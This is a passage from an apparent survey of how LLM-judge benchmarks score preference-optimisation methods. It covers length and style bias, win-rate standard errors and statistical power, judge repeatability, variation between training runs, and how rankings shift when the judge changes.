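| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 18.2 to 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 to 12.8 | 15.8 to 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 to 2.9 | 4.5 to 6.8 |

The corrected scores vary less relative to their size, but changing the prompt still moved four of the six models by 6 to 12 points, more than the gap between most pairs of preference methods. Some of that movement may reflect real differences in quality, because a model prompted to be brief can leave out something useful.

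The regression cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of extra content. It estimates the length effect by comparing prompts on which a model wrote more with those on which it wrote less. If the model's longer answers also contain more useful content, the regression attributes the value of that content to length and removes wins that the model earned. AdapAlpaca's developers, who built a variant of AlpacaEval that compares answers of matched length, argue that this is common. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), their analysis found that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. Singhal and colleagues also accept that optimising for length can be legitimate.

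The opposite error is also possible. The formula has no term for headings, lists, tone or confident detail, so any advantage from these stays in the model term and counts as quality. For example, a method that teaches a model to write neat lists keeps the full advantage from those lists after the correction.

Predictions at equal length are also unreliable when a model almost never writes answers of that length. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the reference model's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but an early version of the length correction raised it to 25.9%. Mildly restraining the length coefficient reduced this to 12.2%. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a constant answer unrelated to the prompt reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

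### How judges weigh style against correctness

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, looked beyond length. They changed Arena-Hard's judging prompt so that the judge rated each pair of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and also gave an overall preference. The tested models included several fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, some GPT models and a very small older model. Four judges, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, gave similar results. These are the average correlations between a model's score on each criterion and its overall score.

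| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The strong style correlation doesn't prove that style determined the verdicts, because a judge that favors an answer overall may rate its style highly for that reason. The follow-up by Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, supports this reading. It used a partly different panel of four judges on Arena-Hard and found correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria, so the judges barely separated style from correctness. They did separate conciseness from the other criteria, but ignored it in their overall verdicts.

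The follow-up also shows that aggregating verdicts inflates such correlations. The five criteria left 26% of the variation in overall preference unexplained for individual verdicts by GPT-4o-mini, and about 90% for one judge based on DeepSeek-R1. After the Bradley–Terry step that turns Arena-Hard verdicts into model scores, the criteria explained nearly all of the variation. Model scores can therefore show a correlation of 0.999 even when many individual verdicts don't follow the criteria.

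Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues also tested this more directly. They took their top-scoring model's answers, altered all of them in one way at a time, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. They added factual errors by hand, changing one important fact in each answer. GPT-4o-mini made the other kinds of changes, under instructions not to alter or remove any factual claims.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score (%) |
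|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8 |
| One important fact made wrong | 13 |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63 |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96 |

A model with a score of 40 would drop to about 35 if every answer contained a serious error, and to below 2 if every answer were sarcastic. This is better evidence than the correlations because the researchers controlled what changed. But sarcasm was the larger change, since it affected every sentence, while the error affected one fact in what was often a long answer. A small judge such as GPT-4o-mini may also have missed errors that it would otherwise have penalized. Either way, making answers more accurate would raise a method's score only a little with this judge, while making them more agreeable could raise it a lot.

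### Preference optimisation on tests with known answers

To check whether higher judge scores came with other improvements, the same team built SOS-Bench ("Substance Outweighs Style"). It combines 19 existing benchmarks, which total 152,380 test items with known answers, and covers world knowledge, instruction-following and safety. The team fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on different SFT datasets and then applied DPO with UltraFeedback.

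| Training | World knowledge (%) | Instruction-following (%) | Safety (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu SFT | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tülu SFT, then DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie SFT | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie SFT, then DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat SFT | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat SFT, then DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

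DPO raised the Arena-Hard score every time, by up to 22.8 points. World knowledge fell every time, by 1.0 to 1.8 points, with a margin of error of about 0.5. The changes in instruction-following, where the margin is about 3.5 points, were too small to distinguish from zero. Safety, with a margin of about 0.3 points, improved clearly only for the Magpie model.

The choice of SFT data had larger effects on the tests with known answers. Before DPO, the Tülu model was about seven points ahead of the Magpie model on both instruction-following and safety, and it also led on world knowledge. The judge nevertheless gave the Magpie model more than four times the Tülu model's score on Arena-Hard.

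Across a wider range of SFT datasets, size was the best predictor of SOS-Bench scores, ahead of how carefully the data was curated. Varied prompts also mattered. For example, training on 400,000 mathematics examples from MetaMath gave an average score of 3.3% on mathematics, compared with 10.7% for Bagel, a general mixture ten times as large. These datasets differ in source and quality as well as size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of scale. But it conflicts with LIMA's argument that 1,000 good examples are enough. The choice of tests may partly explain the conflict, because a small dataset can teach a style that LLM judges score highly without teaching much else. Arena-Hard was the only measure that didn't follow the trend with dataset size.

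The team also applied five preference methods to the UltraChat model.

| Method | World knowledge (%) | Instruction-following (%) | Safety (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 4.4 |
| KTO | 22.1 | 42.4 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| ORPO | 23.6 | 42.9 | 43.1 | 11.5 |
| R-DPO | 21.7 | 39.6 | 47.4 | 13.6 |
| DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 46.8 | 13.8 |
| IPO | 21.3 | 38.6 | 48.5 | 15.7 |

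Among these five methods, the Arena-Hard ranking is nearly the reverse of the rankings for world knowledge and instruction-following (rank correlation −0.9 for each). Five methods are too few to establish a rule, and most of the differences in instruction-following are within the margin of error. The paper also gives the UltraChat SFT model an Arena-Hard score of 9.2 in one table and 4.4 in another, and the DPO model's safety score also differs between tables. DPO's gain on Arena-Hard is therefore either 4.6 or 9.4 points, and DPO may have either raised or lowered safety.

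A point on Arena-Hard isn't equivalent to a point of accuracy, so the judge's scores aren't necessarily misleading just because they moved more. SOS-Bench also leaves out much of what people want from a chatbot, such as a clear explanation or a well-written letter, and preference optimisation may have improved those. But many papers on preference methods report mainly judge scores and conclude that their method improves accuracy, reasoning or safety. These experiments count against that inference, because higher judge scores often came with no improvement on such measures, and sometimes with a decline.

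### Style control, and people's own taste for length

People also tend to prefer long answers. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control for the human votes on Chatbot Arena. The method adds four features to the Bradley–Terry regression: the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and lists. Each difference is divided by the total for both answers, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for far more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

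Length had a coefficient of 0.249, about eight times that of lists, the strongest formatting feature. When length was left out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer. With all four features in the regression, GPT-4o mini dropped from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus climbed from 16th to 10th.

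LLM judges can agree with Chatbot Arena voters partly because both favour longer answers. This complicates the usual defence of LLM judges, which rests on that agreement. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues compared rankings of eight leading models and found a correlation of 0.81 between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena, but only 0.40 between Arena-Hard and HELM, a collection of tests with known answers. The 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena that Dubois and colleagues reported has the same limitation, because the early 2024 ratings they used did not control for style.

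*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later added emoji counts and emotional tone to the list of features. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) applies style control to another leaderboard based on human preferences. Like the length-controlled win rate, all these adjustments rely on observational data, in which style and quality can be correlated. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) cautions that a positive tone may also go together with better answers.

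### Do newer judges have the same biases?

Two studies seem to disagree about whether judges prefer longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MT-Bench answer pairs, the correlation between the length difference and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges and found a clear preference for longer answers in three of them. All five were also among the first study's 21, so the choice of judges can't explain the difference.

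The paired answers in MT-Bench differ in quality as well as length, so the overall correlation can hide a preference for length. Soumik instead used 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, almost three times as long, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. In another set, the two answers had the same content but only one used markdown, the simple markup that produces headings, bold text and lists. A score of 0 means no preference, and a score of 1 means the judge always chose the longer or the formatted answer.

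| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Controlled pairs are the better test of bias, although 50 pairs give only rough estimates. When the shorter answer was a truncated, incomplete version of the longer one, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. So the judges favour length when it adds useful content, but some also favour padding.

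The preference for formatting is stronger and more widespread, and length control doesn't correct for it. It also seems stronger than the human preference. On 30 of the markdown pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. This is a small sample, and Soumik tested no judge released after 2025. Norman and colleagues included models from early 2026, but they limit their conclusion about length to the single judging prompt they used.

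In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that surface features alone could predict 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge can therefore agree with many of those votes without assessing the content. Such shortcuts are hard to remove. RewardBench, a test for reward models and judges, was meant to control for length by keeping the preferred answers no longer than the rejected ones, but as a result the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of pairs.

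The same study tested whether seven judges notice changes in substance. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence, and the researchers then made small edits to the claim. Some edits, such as reordering clauses, should not have affected the verdict, while others, such as extending a result from one river basin to all basins, should have changed it. Human annotators confirmed which edits should change the verdict. When the threshold for a verdict was set so that the judges ignored about 95% of the harmless edits, they responded to only 32% of the important ones. They were especially likely to miss edits that made a claim sound more certain without widening its scope. If judges of chatbot answers have the same weakness, a training method that makes a model overconfident will lose few comparisons as a result.

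## How small a difference can these benchmarks detect?

A judge's bias toward length or confident wording shifts scores in a consistent direction, but scores also vary randomly. A benchmark includes only a few hundred of the possible prompts, the judge can give different verdicts on the same responses, and retraining with the same settings produces a slightly different model. Together, these determine the noise floor, the smallest difference that can be distinguished from random variation. Many published differences between alignment methods are smaller than the noise floor.

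### The standard error of a win rate

Suppose the judge returns a win (1) or a loss (0) on each of $N$ prompts, and the tested model would win a share $p$ of all prompts of this kind. One verdict then has variance $p(1-p)$. Averaging $N$ independent verdicts divides the variance by $N$, so the standard error of the win rate, in percentage points, is

$$\text{SE} = 100\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

With 805 prompts and $p = 0.5$, the standard error is 1.76 points, so the measured win rate falls within 3.5 points (1.96 standard errors) of the true one in about 95% of cases. Win rates near 0% or 100% vary less. The *AlpacaEval* documentation lists standard errors that match the formula, such as 1.7 points for a model at 41.2% and 0.7 for GPT-4 at 95.3%.

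For AlpacaEval 2, which averages probabilities, the formula gives an upper limit. Probabilities with an average of $p$ have a variance of at most $p(1-p)$, reached only when every one is 0 or 1. *AlphaPO* (Gupta, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists errors of 1.25 to 1.47 points for win rates between 22% and 67%, about 15% to 18% below the formula's values.

For the gap between two independent win rates, the variances add:

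$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2}$$

Near 50%, that is 2.5 points with 805 prompts, so a gap must exceed 4.9 points to be significant at the usual 5% level.

AlpacaFarm's comparison of PPO with best-of-1024 doesn't reach that level under either kind of judge. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a margin to the DPO loss and call the method constrained preference optimisation (CPO). They describe its AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 25.15% as the best among the methods they compared, but its lead over DPO, at 24.60%, doesn't reach that level either.

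| Comparison | Gap (points) | Standard error | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO against best-of-1024, human raters | 4.4 | 2.5 | −0.5 to 9.3 | 0.08 |
| PPO against best-of-1024, simulated judge | 1.8 | 2.5 | −3.1 to 6.7 | 0.47 |
| CPO against DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | 0.55 | 2.2 | −3.7 to 4.8 | 0.80 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two methods were equally good. CPO's lead is four or five prompts out of 805, and equally good methods would produce a gap at least that large 80% of the time. The intervals are also too wide to show that any of these methods are equal. Best-of-1024 could be almost seven points worse than PPO and still produce the simulated near-tie. Showing equality requires an equivalence test.

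The evidence for CPO is stronger on Arena-Hard, where it scored 32.6% to DPO's 28.9% and the 90% intervals don't overlap. But those intervals are surprisingly narrow. Yang and colleagues report −1.7 and +1.5 points around DPO's score, while the formula gives 3.3 points either way for that win rate on 500 prompts. Arena-Hard's graded verdicts and its two judgements per prompt should remove some variation, though probably not half of it. If the software treats several judgements on one prompt as independent evidence, the intervals are too narrow. By the formula, the 3.7-point gap has a standard error of 2.9 points and could be due to chance.

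### The error beside a length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval also prints a misleadingly small error for the length-controlled win rate. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) tested direct Nash optimisation (DNO), an iterative relative of DPO. Their raw win rates had standard errors of up to 1.9 points, but the errors printed for the length-controlled rates were never above 0.26. Tsai and colleagues point out that the smaller figure describes the fit of the regression and isn't a sampling error.

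The regression's predicted probabilities are much smoother than the verdicts behind them. A different set of 805 prompts would produce different verdicts and a different fitted curve, and the printed error omits most of this variation. Near a 50% win rate, a real sampling error of 0.26 points would require about 37,000 prompts. To estimate the real error, researchers can resample the 805 prompts with replacement many times and refit the regression each time.

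The choice of standard error matters for one of the study's headline results. After three rounds of DNO, Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than the untouched 70B version, with GPT-4o as both reference model and judge. The raw gap was 8.32 points, or 3.4 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. The length-controlled gap was only 3.92 points. That would appear to be more than ten standard errors if we used the printed error. But if the true sampling error is about as large as for the raw rate, the gap is only 1.6 standard errors, which isn't significant.

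### Pairing the prompts

So far the calculation has treated two win rates as if they came from separate sets of prompts. In practice both methods answer the same prompts and face the same reference answers. Some prompts are easy to win because the reference answer is poor, and others are nearly impossible. An unusually easy set of prompts raises both scores, so much of this variation cancels when researchers subtract the scores prompt by prompt. The standard error of the gap becomes

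$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = 100\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\rho s_1 s_2}{N}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the two methods' scores across prompts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between those scores.

In the invented ten-prompt example from the start, the SFT and DPO models' probabilities have standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.21 and a correlation of 0.68. Pairing them by prompt reduces the standard error of the seven-point gap between their averages from 10.1 points to 5.8.

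When each verdict is a win or a loss, only the prompts on which the two methods get different verdicts contribute to the gap. For two methods near 50%, a correlation of 0.5 means that the verdicts differ on a quarter of the prompts, about 200 out of 805. But pairing doesn't help enough when a lead is as small as CPO's. Counted in whole wins, the best case would be five prompts that only CPO won and none that only DPO won. A fair coin tossed five times lands on the same side every time with a probability of 0.06, so even this result would not be significant.

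Comparing two methods prompt by prompt can change whether a gap of a few points is statistically significant. Gupta and colleagues' AlphaPO changes the shape of SimPO's reward, and with Mistral-7B its win rate was 34.1%, against 31.1% for SimPO. The p-value for that difference is 0.13 if the two rates are treated as independent, but 0.03 if the methods' results have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts. Gupta and colleagues counted the prompts on which only one of the two methods beat the reference model, and AlphaPO won more of them. But their table gives a separate error for each model and none for the gap.

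Ayyagari warns against two common shortcuts. The first is to call two models tied whenever their separate intervals overlap, which finds too many ties because it ignores the fact that both models answered the same prompts. The second is to check whether each model's interval includes 50%, which only compares that model with the reference model. Two models at 80% and 78% both clearly beat the reference model, but the difference between them may still be too small for the benchmark to detect.

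### How many prompts a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it finds a significant gap when a real one exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. At the 5% significance level, the true gap then has to be

$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\text{SE}_{\text{gap}}$$

The first number is the threshold for significance. The second adds enough for 80% of results to exceed that threshold. For win rates near 50%, this gives the following detectable gaps.

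| Prompts | Example | Unpaired (points) | Paired, correlation 0.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | The subset of AlpacaEval used for *PLC-DPO* | 14.0 | 9.9 |
| 500 | Arena-Hard | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| 805 | AlpacaEval | 7.0 | 4.9 |
| 4,900 | – | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 9,800 | – | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Halving the detectable gap takes four times as many prompts. Standard errors are somewhat smaller at win rates near 20%, but detecting a half-point gap there, like those between the DPO variants in Qu and colleagues' results, would still take about 100,000 prompts, or 50,000 with pairing. The gain of almost 17 points that Gorbatovski and colleagues found when they added DPO to SFT is far larger than the noise.

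If a refinement of DPO is truly two points better, an unpaired comparison on 805 prompts will find a significant gap only about one time in eight, and the refinement will score below plain DPO about one time in five. A significant result requires a measured gap of at least 4.9 points, more than twice the true one. If researchers publish mainly their significant results, small improvements will look larger in the literature than they are, even if researchers run every experiment honestly.

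### How judge errors shrink a gap

These calculations take the judge's verdict as the quantity of interest. If the question is which answers are really better, mistaken verdicts make the gap harder to see. Let $p$ now be the share of prompts on which the tested model's answer really is better than the reference model's, and suppose the judge picks the better answer with probability $a$, whichever model wrote it. The tested model then gets a correct win on a share $ap$ of the prompts and a mistaken one on $(1-a)(1-p)$. Adding these gives

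$$\text{observed win rate} = (1-a) + (2a-1)\,p$$

If the judge is right 65% of the time ($a = 0.65$), a method with a true win rate of 40% scores 47%, and one with a true win rate of 50% scores 50%, so a true gap of ten points appears as three. Judge error multiplies the gap by $2a-1$ and the number of prompts needed to detect it by $1/(2a-1)^2$, which is about 11 at $a = 0.65$ and 2.8 at $a = 0.8$. With a 65% judge, an unpaired comparison on 805 prompts would reliably detect only a true gap of 23 points or more.

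The 65% figure is close to how often AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators agreed with the human majority. The *AlpacaEval* documentation gives 69.2% for its first GPT-4 judge. But a majority of three or four crowd-workers is often wrong, so agreement with it probably understates a judge's accuracy.

The formula also holds only if one of the two answers is really better, the judge is equally accurate on every prompt, and its mistakes don't depend on which method wrote the answer.

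The assumption of equal accuracy does not fit real scores. At $a = 0.65$, no model could score below 35%, but the Mistral-7B SFT model of Meng and colleagues scored 6.2% against GPT-4 Turbo. Judges evidently make few mistakes when one answer is much worse, but many when the two are close in quality. The shrinkage is therefore greatest on prompts where the tested model's answer is about as good as the reference model's. These are also the prompts where a small improvement could change the verdict.

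If the judge's mistakes depend on the method, they can create a gap where none exists. Suppose two methods each give the better answer on 40% of prompts. The judge is right 65% of the time for the first method, which therefore scores 47%. The second method writes in a style the judge favours, so the judge correctly picks its better answers 80% of the time but also picks half of its worse ones. It scores $0.8 \times 40 + 0.5 \times 60 = 62\%$. Using more prompts doesn't correct this false 15-point lead and makes it look more certain.

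Repeating each judgment and taking the majority verdict removes only some of the error. According to the *AlpacaEval* documentation, a single verdict from the first GPT-4 judge differs from the majority of three other verdicts by the same judge on 14.6% of pairs. A majority vote would remove much of that inconsistency, but the majority of four GPT-4 verdicts still differs from the majority of four human verdicts on 28.4% of pairs. With only four votes on each side, this figure probably overestimates the disagreement that would remain with more votes, according to the documentation.

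### How repeatable are the verdicts?

Ayyagari tested whether four judges on Google Cloud give repeatable verdicts when their versions are fixed and their temperature is set to zero, so that they always pick the most probable next token. Researchers often assume that judges do under these settings. Ten models from Google, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba answered the prompts of Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench once, and each judge then evaluated the same stored answers ten times.

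The main measure is the flip rate, the probability that two runs give different verdicts on the same item. If seven of ten runs give "win" and three give "loss", the verdicts differ in 21 of the 45 possible pairs, so that item's flip rate is 47%. The table shows averages over all items. For MT-Bench, which has no reference model, a flip is a change in which of two models gets the higher grade.

| Judge | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | MT-Bench, first turn (%) | Mean MT-Bench grade |
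|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (main judge) | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 9.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 12.2 | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6 | – | 14.7 | 7.64 |

About 13% of the main judge's verdicts on the first two benchmarks changed at least once across runs. On the items where the verdict changed, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Ayyagari did not establish the cause but suggests known features of cloud computing, such as rounding differences that depend on which other requests the server is processing. The servers may have returned some stored verdicts instead of running the judge again, so the true flip rates could be higher and Haiku may be less consistent than it looks.

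This inconsistency barely affected the main judge's rankings because it added little noise to the win rates. The top one, top three and top five contained the same models in all ten runs, and no model switched between beating and losing to the reference model. A flip rate of 5.3% adds at most half that, or 0.026, to the variance of a single verdict. Over 805 prompts, flips alone give the win rate a standard error of under 0.6 points, compared with a total of about 1.8.

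Rankings of models with similar win rates were less stable. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, with average win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% on AlpacaEval 2, swapped places in four of the ten runs. Rankings from the Sonnet judges also varied more between runs. On Arena-Hard, two runs with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge produced different top threes at least half the time.

### The choice of prompts matters more

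Ayyagari then used a bootstrap to estimate how much the rankings would change with different prompts. Each round draws a new set of prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and uses it for both models in a comparison. For each prompt, it picks one of the ten judge runs, then recalculates the scores. After 20,000 rounds, Ayyagari called two models adjacent in the ranking indistinguishable if the higher one had stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of them.

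Ten models form nine neighbouring pairs. The table shows in how many pairs the two models were indistinguishable when only the prompts varied, when only the judge runs varied, and when both varied.

| Benchmark | Judge | Prompts only | Judge runs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
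| Arena-Hard | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

For the main judge, four to six of the nine pairs were too close to tell apart. The main limit is the number of prompts. A perfectly repeatable judge would hardly have helped, because varying the judge runs as well as the prompts made only one more pair too close to tell apart, in one of the seven rows.

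The counts depend on which models are in the ranking, and these ten ranged from small, cheap models to leading commercial ones. Variants of one alignment method, trained from the same SFT model, are likely to have closer scores. Ayyagari concludes that gaps below three points on Arena-Hard, or below 0.2 grades on MT-Bench, don't support a claim that one model is better. The Arena-Hard threshold is lenient, because if two models' results on the same 500 prompts have a correlation of 0.5 and win rates are near 50%, the paired gap must be about 4.4 points to be statistically significant.

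The judges also ranked the models differently. On Arena-Hard, Kendall's tau between the main judge's ranking and Sonnet 4.5's was 0.64, so they ordered about 8 of the 45 pairs of models differently. With Sonnet 4.6 it was 0.42, or about 13 pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, the three judges with complete results agreed much more closely, with values from 0.87 to 0.96. A length limit cut off roughly 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, which may explain some of the disagreement on Arena-Hard, since judges may treat unfinished answers differently.

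Ayyagari also chose 15 expected orderings, based mostly on how developers and public leaderboards rank the models. The main judge reproduced 12 of them in every run, but only eight held in every run of every judge. One of the four that dropped out put Gemini 2.5 Pro above Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard, and Gemini was the only judge to support it. That could be a bias toward its own answers or another effect of the truncation.

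### Variation between training runs

All of these errors describe one trained model. A claim that one *method* beats another also has to allow for variation between training runs, which can differ in the order of the examples or in the answers that the model samples for its own training data. If runs of a method vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma_t$, and researchers train $k$ models per method, the standard error of the gap is roughly

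$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_t^2}{k} + \text{SE}_{\text{prompts}}^2}$$

If $\sigma_t$ were 1.5 points, for example, a paired comparison on 805 prompts with one model per method would have a standard error of 2.8 points instead of 1.8, and the detectable gap would grow from 4.9 to 7.7 points. Using five models per method would reduce the gap to about 5.6 points. Adding prompts doesn't reduce the first term.

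Few papers on preference methods measure $\sigma_t$. Oh and colleagues found, using three seeds, that it can be very large when training is unstable. Tsai and colleagues trained each model once and say that the variation between their runs is unknown. When they varied the number of answers sampled per prompt from one to seven, the length-controlled win rate moved between 43.9% and 46.0% with no trend. This is consistent with random variation, but single runs can't confirm it. Tsai and colleagues therefore treat gaps of a few points as suggestive and don't claim that close scores show the methods are equally good.

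Differences in setup can change win rates by far more. Yang and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using pairs ranked by the same reward model, ArmoRM. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO won 24.6% in one paper and 45.6% in the other, and SimPO won 23.5% and 46.5%. Neither the choice of prompts nor the judge's inconsistency could plausibly produce gaps of over 20 points, so the cause more likely lies in the training settings or in how the models generated their answers. Tsai and colleagues found that switching between two learning rates was enough to change win rates by 5 to 10 points.

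Choosing the best of several runs adds an error that the standard formulas don't include. If five settings are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above their mean. Gupta and colleagues report their best runs. They also note that researchers commonly tune SimPO's settings for its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and then report its win rate on that same benchmark.

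Yang and colleagues tested five values of CPO's margin setting between 0.2 and 0.4, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The win rates were 27.1%, 28.4%, 26.3%, 26.1% and 27.5%, with no smooth trend. The highest came from a margin of 0.25, which they used for their main results, and was 1.3 points above the average of the five. CPO's lead over DPO was 0.55 points. If they chose 0.25 because it scored highest, that choice alone could explain the lead.

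## Does the ranking of methods survive a change of judge?

In October 2026, Qu and colleagues re-evaluated a set of published models with a new judge, and SFT moved from last place to first. Random variation can swap two methods with similar scores, but it rarely moves a method that far.

### SFT moves from last place to first

Meng and colleagues released the Llama-3-8B SFT model from their SimPO study, along with versions of it trained further with different preference losses. They scored these models on Arena-Hard with a version of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI has since retired. Qu and colleagues scored the released models with GPT-4.1 on both the original benchmark and Arena-Hard 2.0, which uses OpenAI's o3-mini as its reference model. They also trained their own models with the same recipe and tested those on AlpacaEval 2.

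| Method | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo (%) | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 (%) | Arena-Hard 2.0, GPT-4.1 (%) | AlpacaEval 2, newly trained models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.3 | 26.4 | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| CPO | 5.8 | 22.4 | 7.4 | 11.2 |
| SimPO | 23.4 | 20.1 | 1.8 | 19.7 |
| DPO | 15.9 | 16.3 | 2.3 | 19.2 |
| R-DPO | 17.2 | 14.5 | 1.4 | 19.5 |
| IPO | 17.8 | 13.4 | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| ORPO | 10.8 | 12.4 | 1.1 | 6.4 |
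| KTO | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.7 | 16.9 |
| SLiC-HF | 6.0 | 7.7 | 0.5 | 10.1 |

The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled. CPO here stands for contrastive preference optimisation, not the constrained preference optimisation of Yang and colleagues.

With GPT-4.1 as judge, every preference method appears to have made the SFT model worse. SFT leads DPO by ten points and CPO by four. Based on the 95% intervals that Qu and colleagues report, the first lead is about eight standard errors and the second is more than three, so neither is likely to be due to chance.

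SFT gained 23 points and CPO almost 17 when the judge changed, while the other seven methods stayed within five points of their original scores. The rank correlation between the two sets of Arena-Hard scores is −0.15 for all nine methods but 0.82 without SFT and CPO. So the old ranking mostly survived, except that SFT and CPO jumped from the bottom to the top.

It is hard to think of a change in what the judge rewards that would explain these results. If GPT-4.1 penalized the style that preference training produces, the scores of the preference methods should have fallen, but DPO's barely moved. Higher scores for weak answers in general could have offset that penalty, but the two effects would have had to cancel almost exactly for seven methods. A penalty for long answers doesn't fit either, because CPO's answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's in Meng and colleagues' study. A reward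 for staying close to SFT also doesn't fit, because CPO's loss includes an SFT term, but so do those of ORPO and SLiC-HF, which gained less than two points each.

The other possibility is that the answers changed. Unless Qu and colleagues reused the original answers, the models had to write new ones, and a different chat template, length limit or stopping rule can help one model and hurt another. The error could also be in the original evaluation, if something there spoiled the SFT model's answers. The agreement between the two GPT-4.1 columns doesn't settle this, since both would contain the same error. A well-known model such as Meta's own Llama-3-8B-Instruct would have been a useful check. It scored 22.3% with the original judge, and an implausible score under GPT-4.1 would have pointed to a fault in the setup.

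The re-evaluation is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4.1 prefers SFT. Qu and colleagues conclude only that results from the two judging setups may not be comparable. But the experiment shows that other researchers can fail to reproduce a published ranking even when they test the same models on the same prompts.

### Judges related to the models they score

A new judge can also change a ranking if the old judge had a connection to one of the methods. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, for example, the critic was also the evaluator. The connection can also be less direct, since a judge may favour its own answers or those from its own model family or from models that learned from it.

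Favouritism is hard to measure, because a judge that scores its own answers highly may simply write good answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports raw scores from ten judges. GPT-5.5 gave its own answers 0.86 points more than those of other models, while Grok 4.3 gave its own 0.67 points less. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test that uses only wrong answers. If a judge picks its own wrong answer 40% of the time on hard questions, and an equally wrong answer from a similar model 35% of the time, only the difference of five percentage points counts as self-preference, and the rest is ordinary error.

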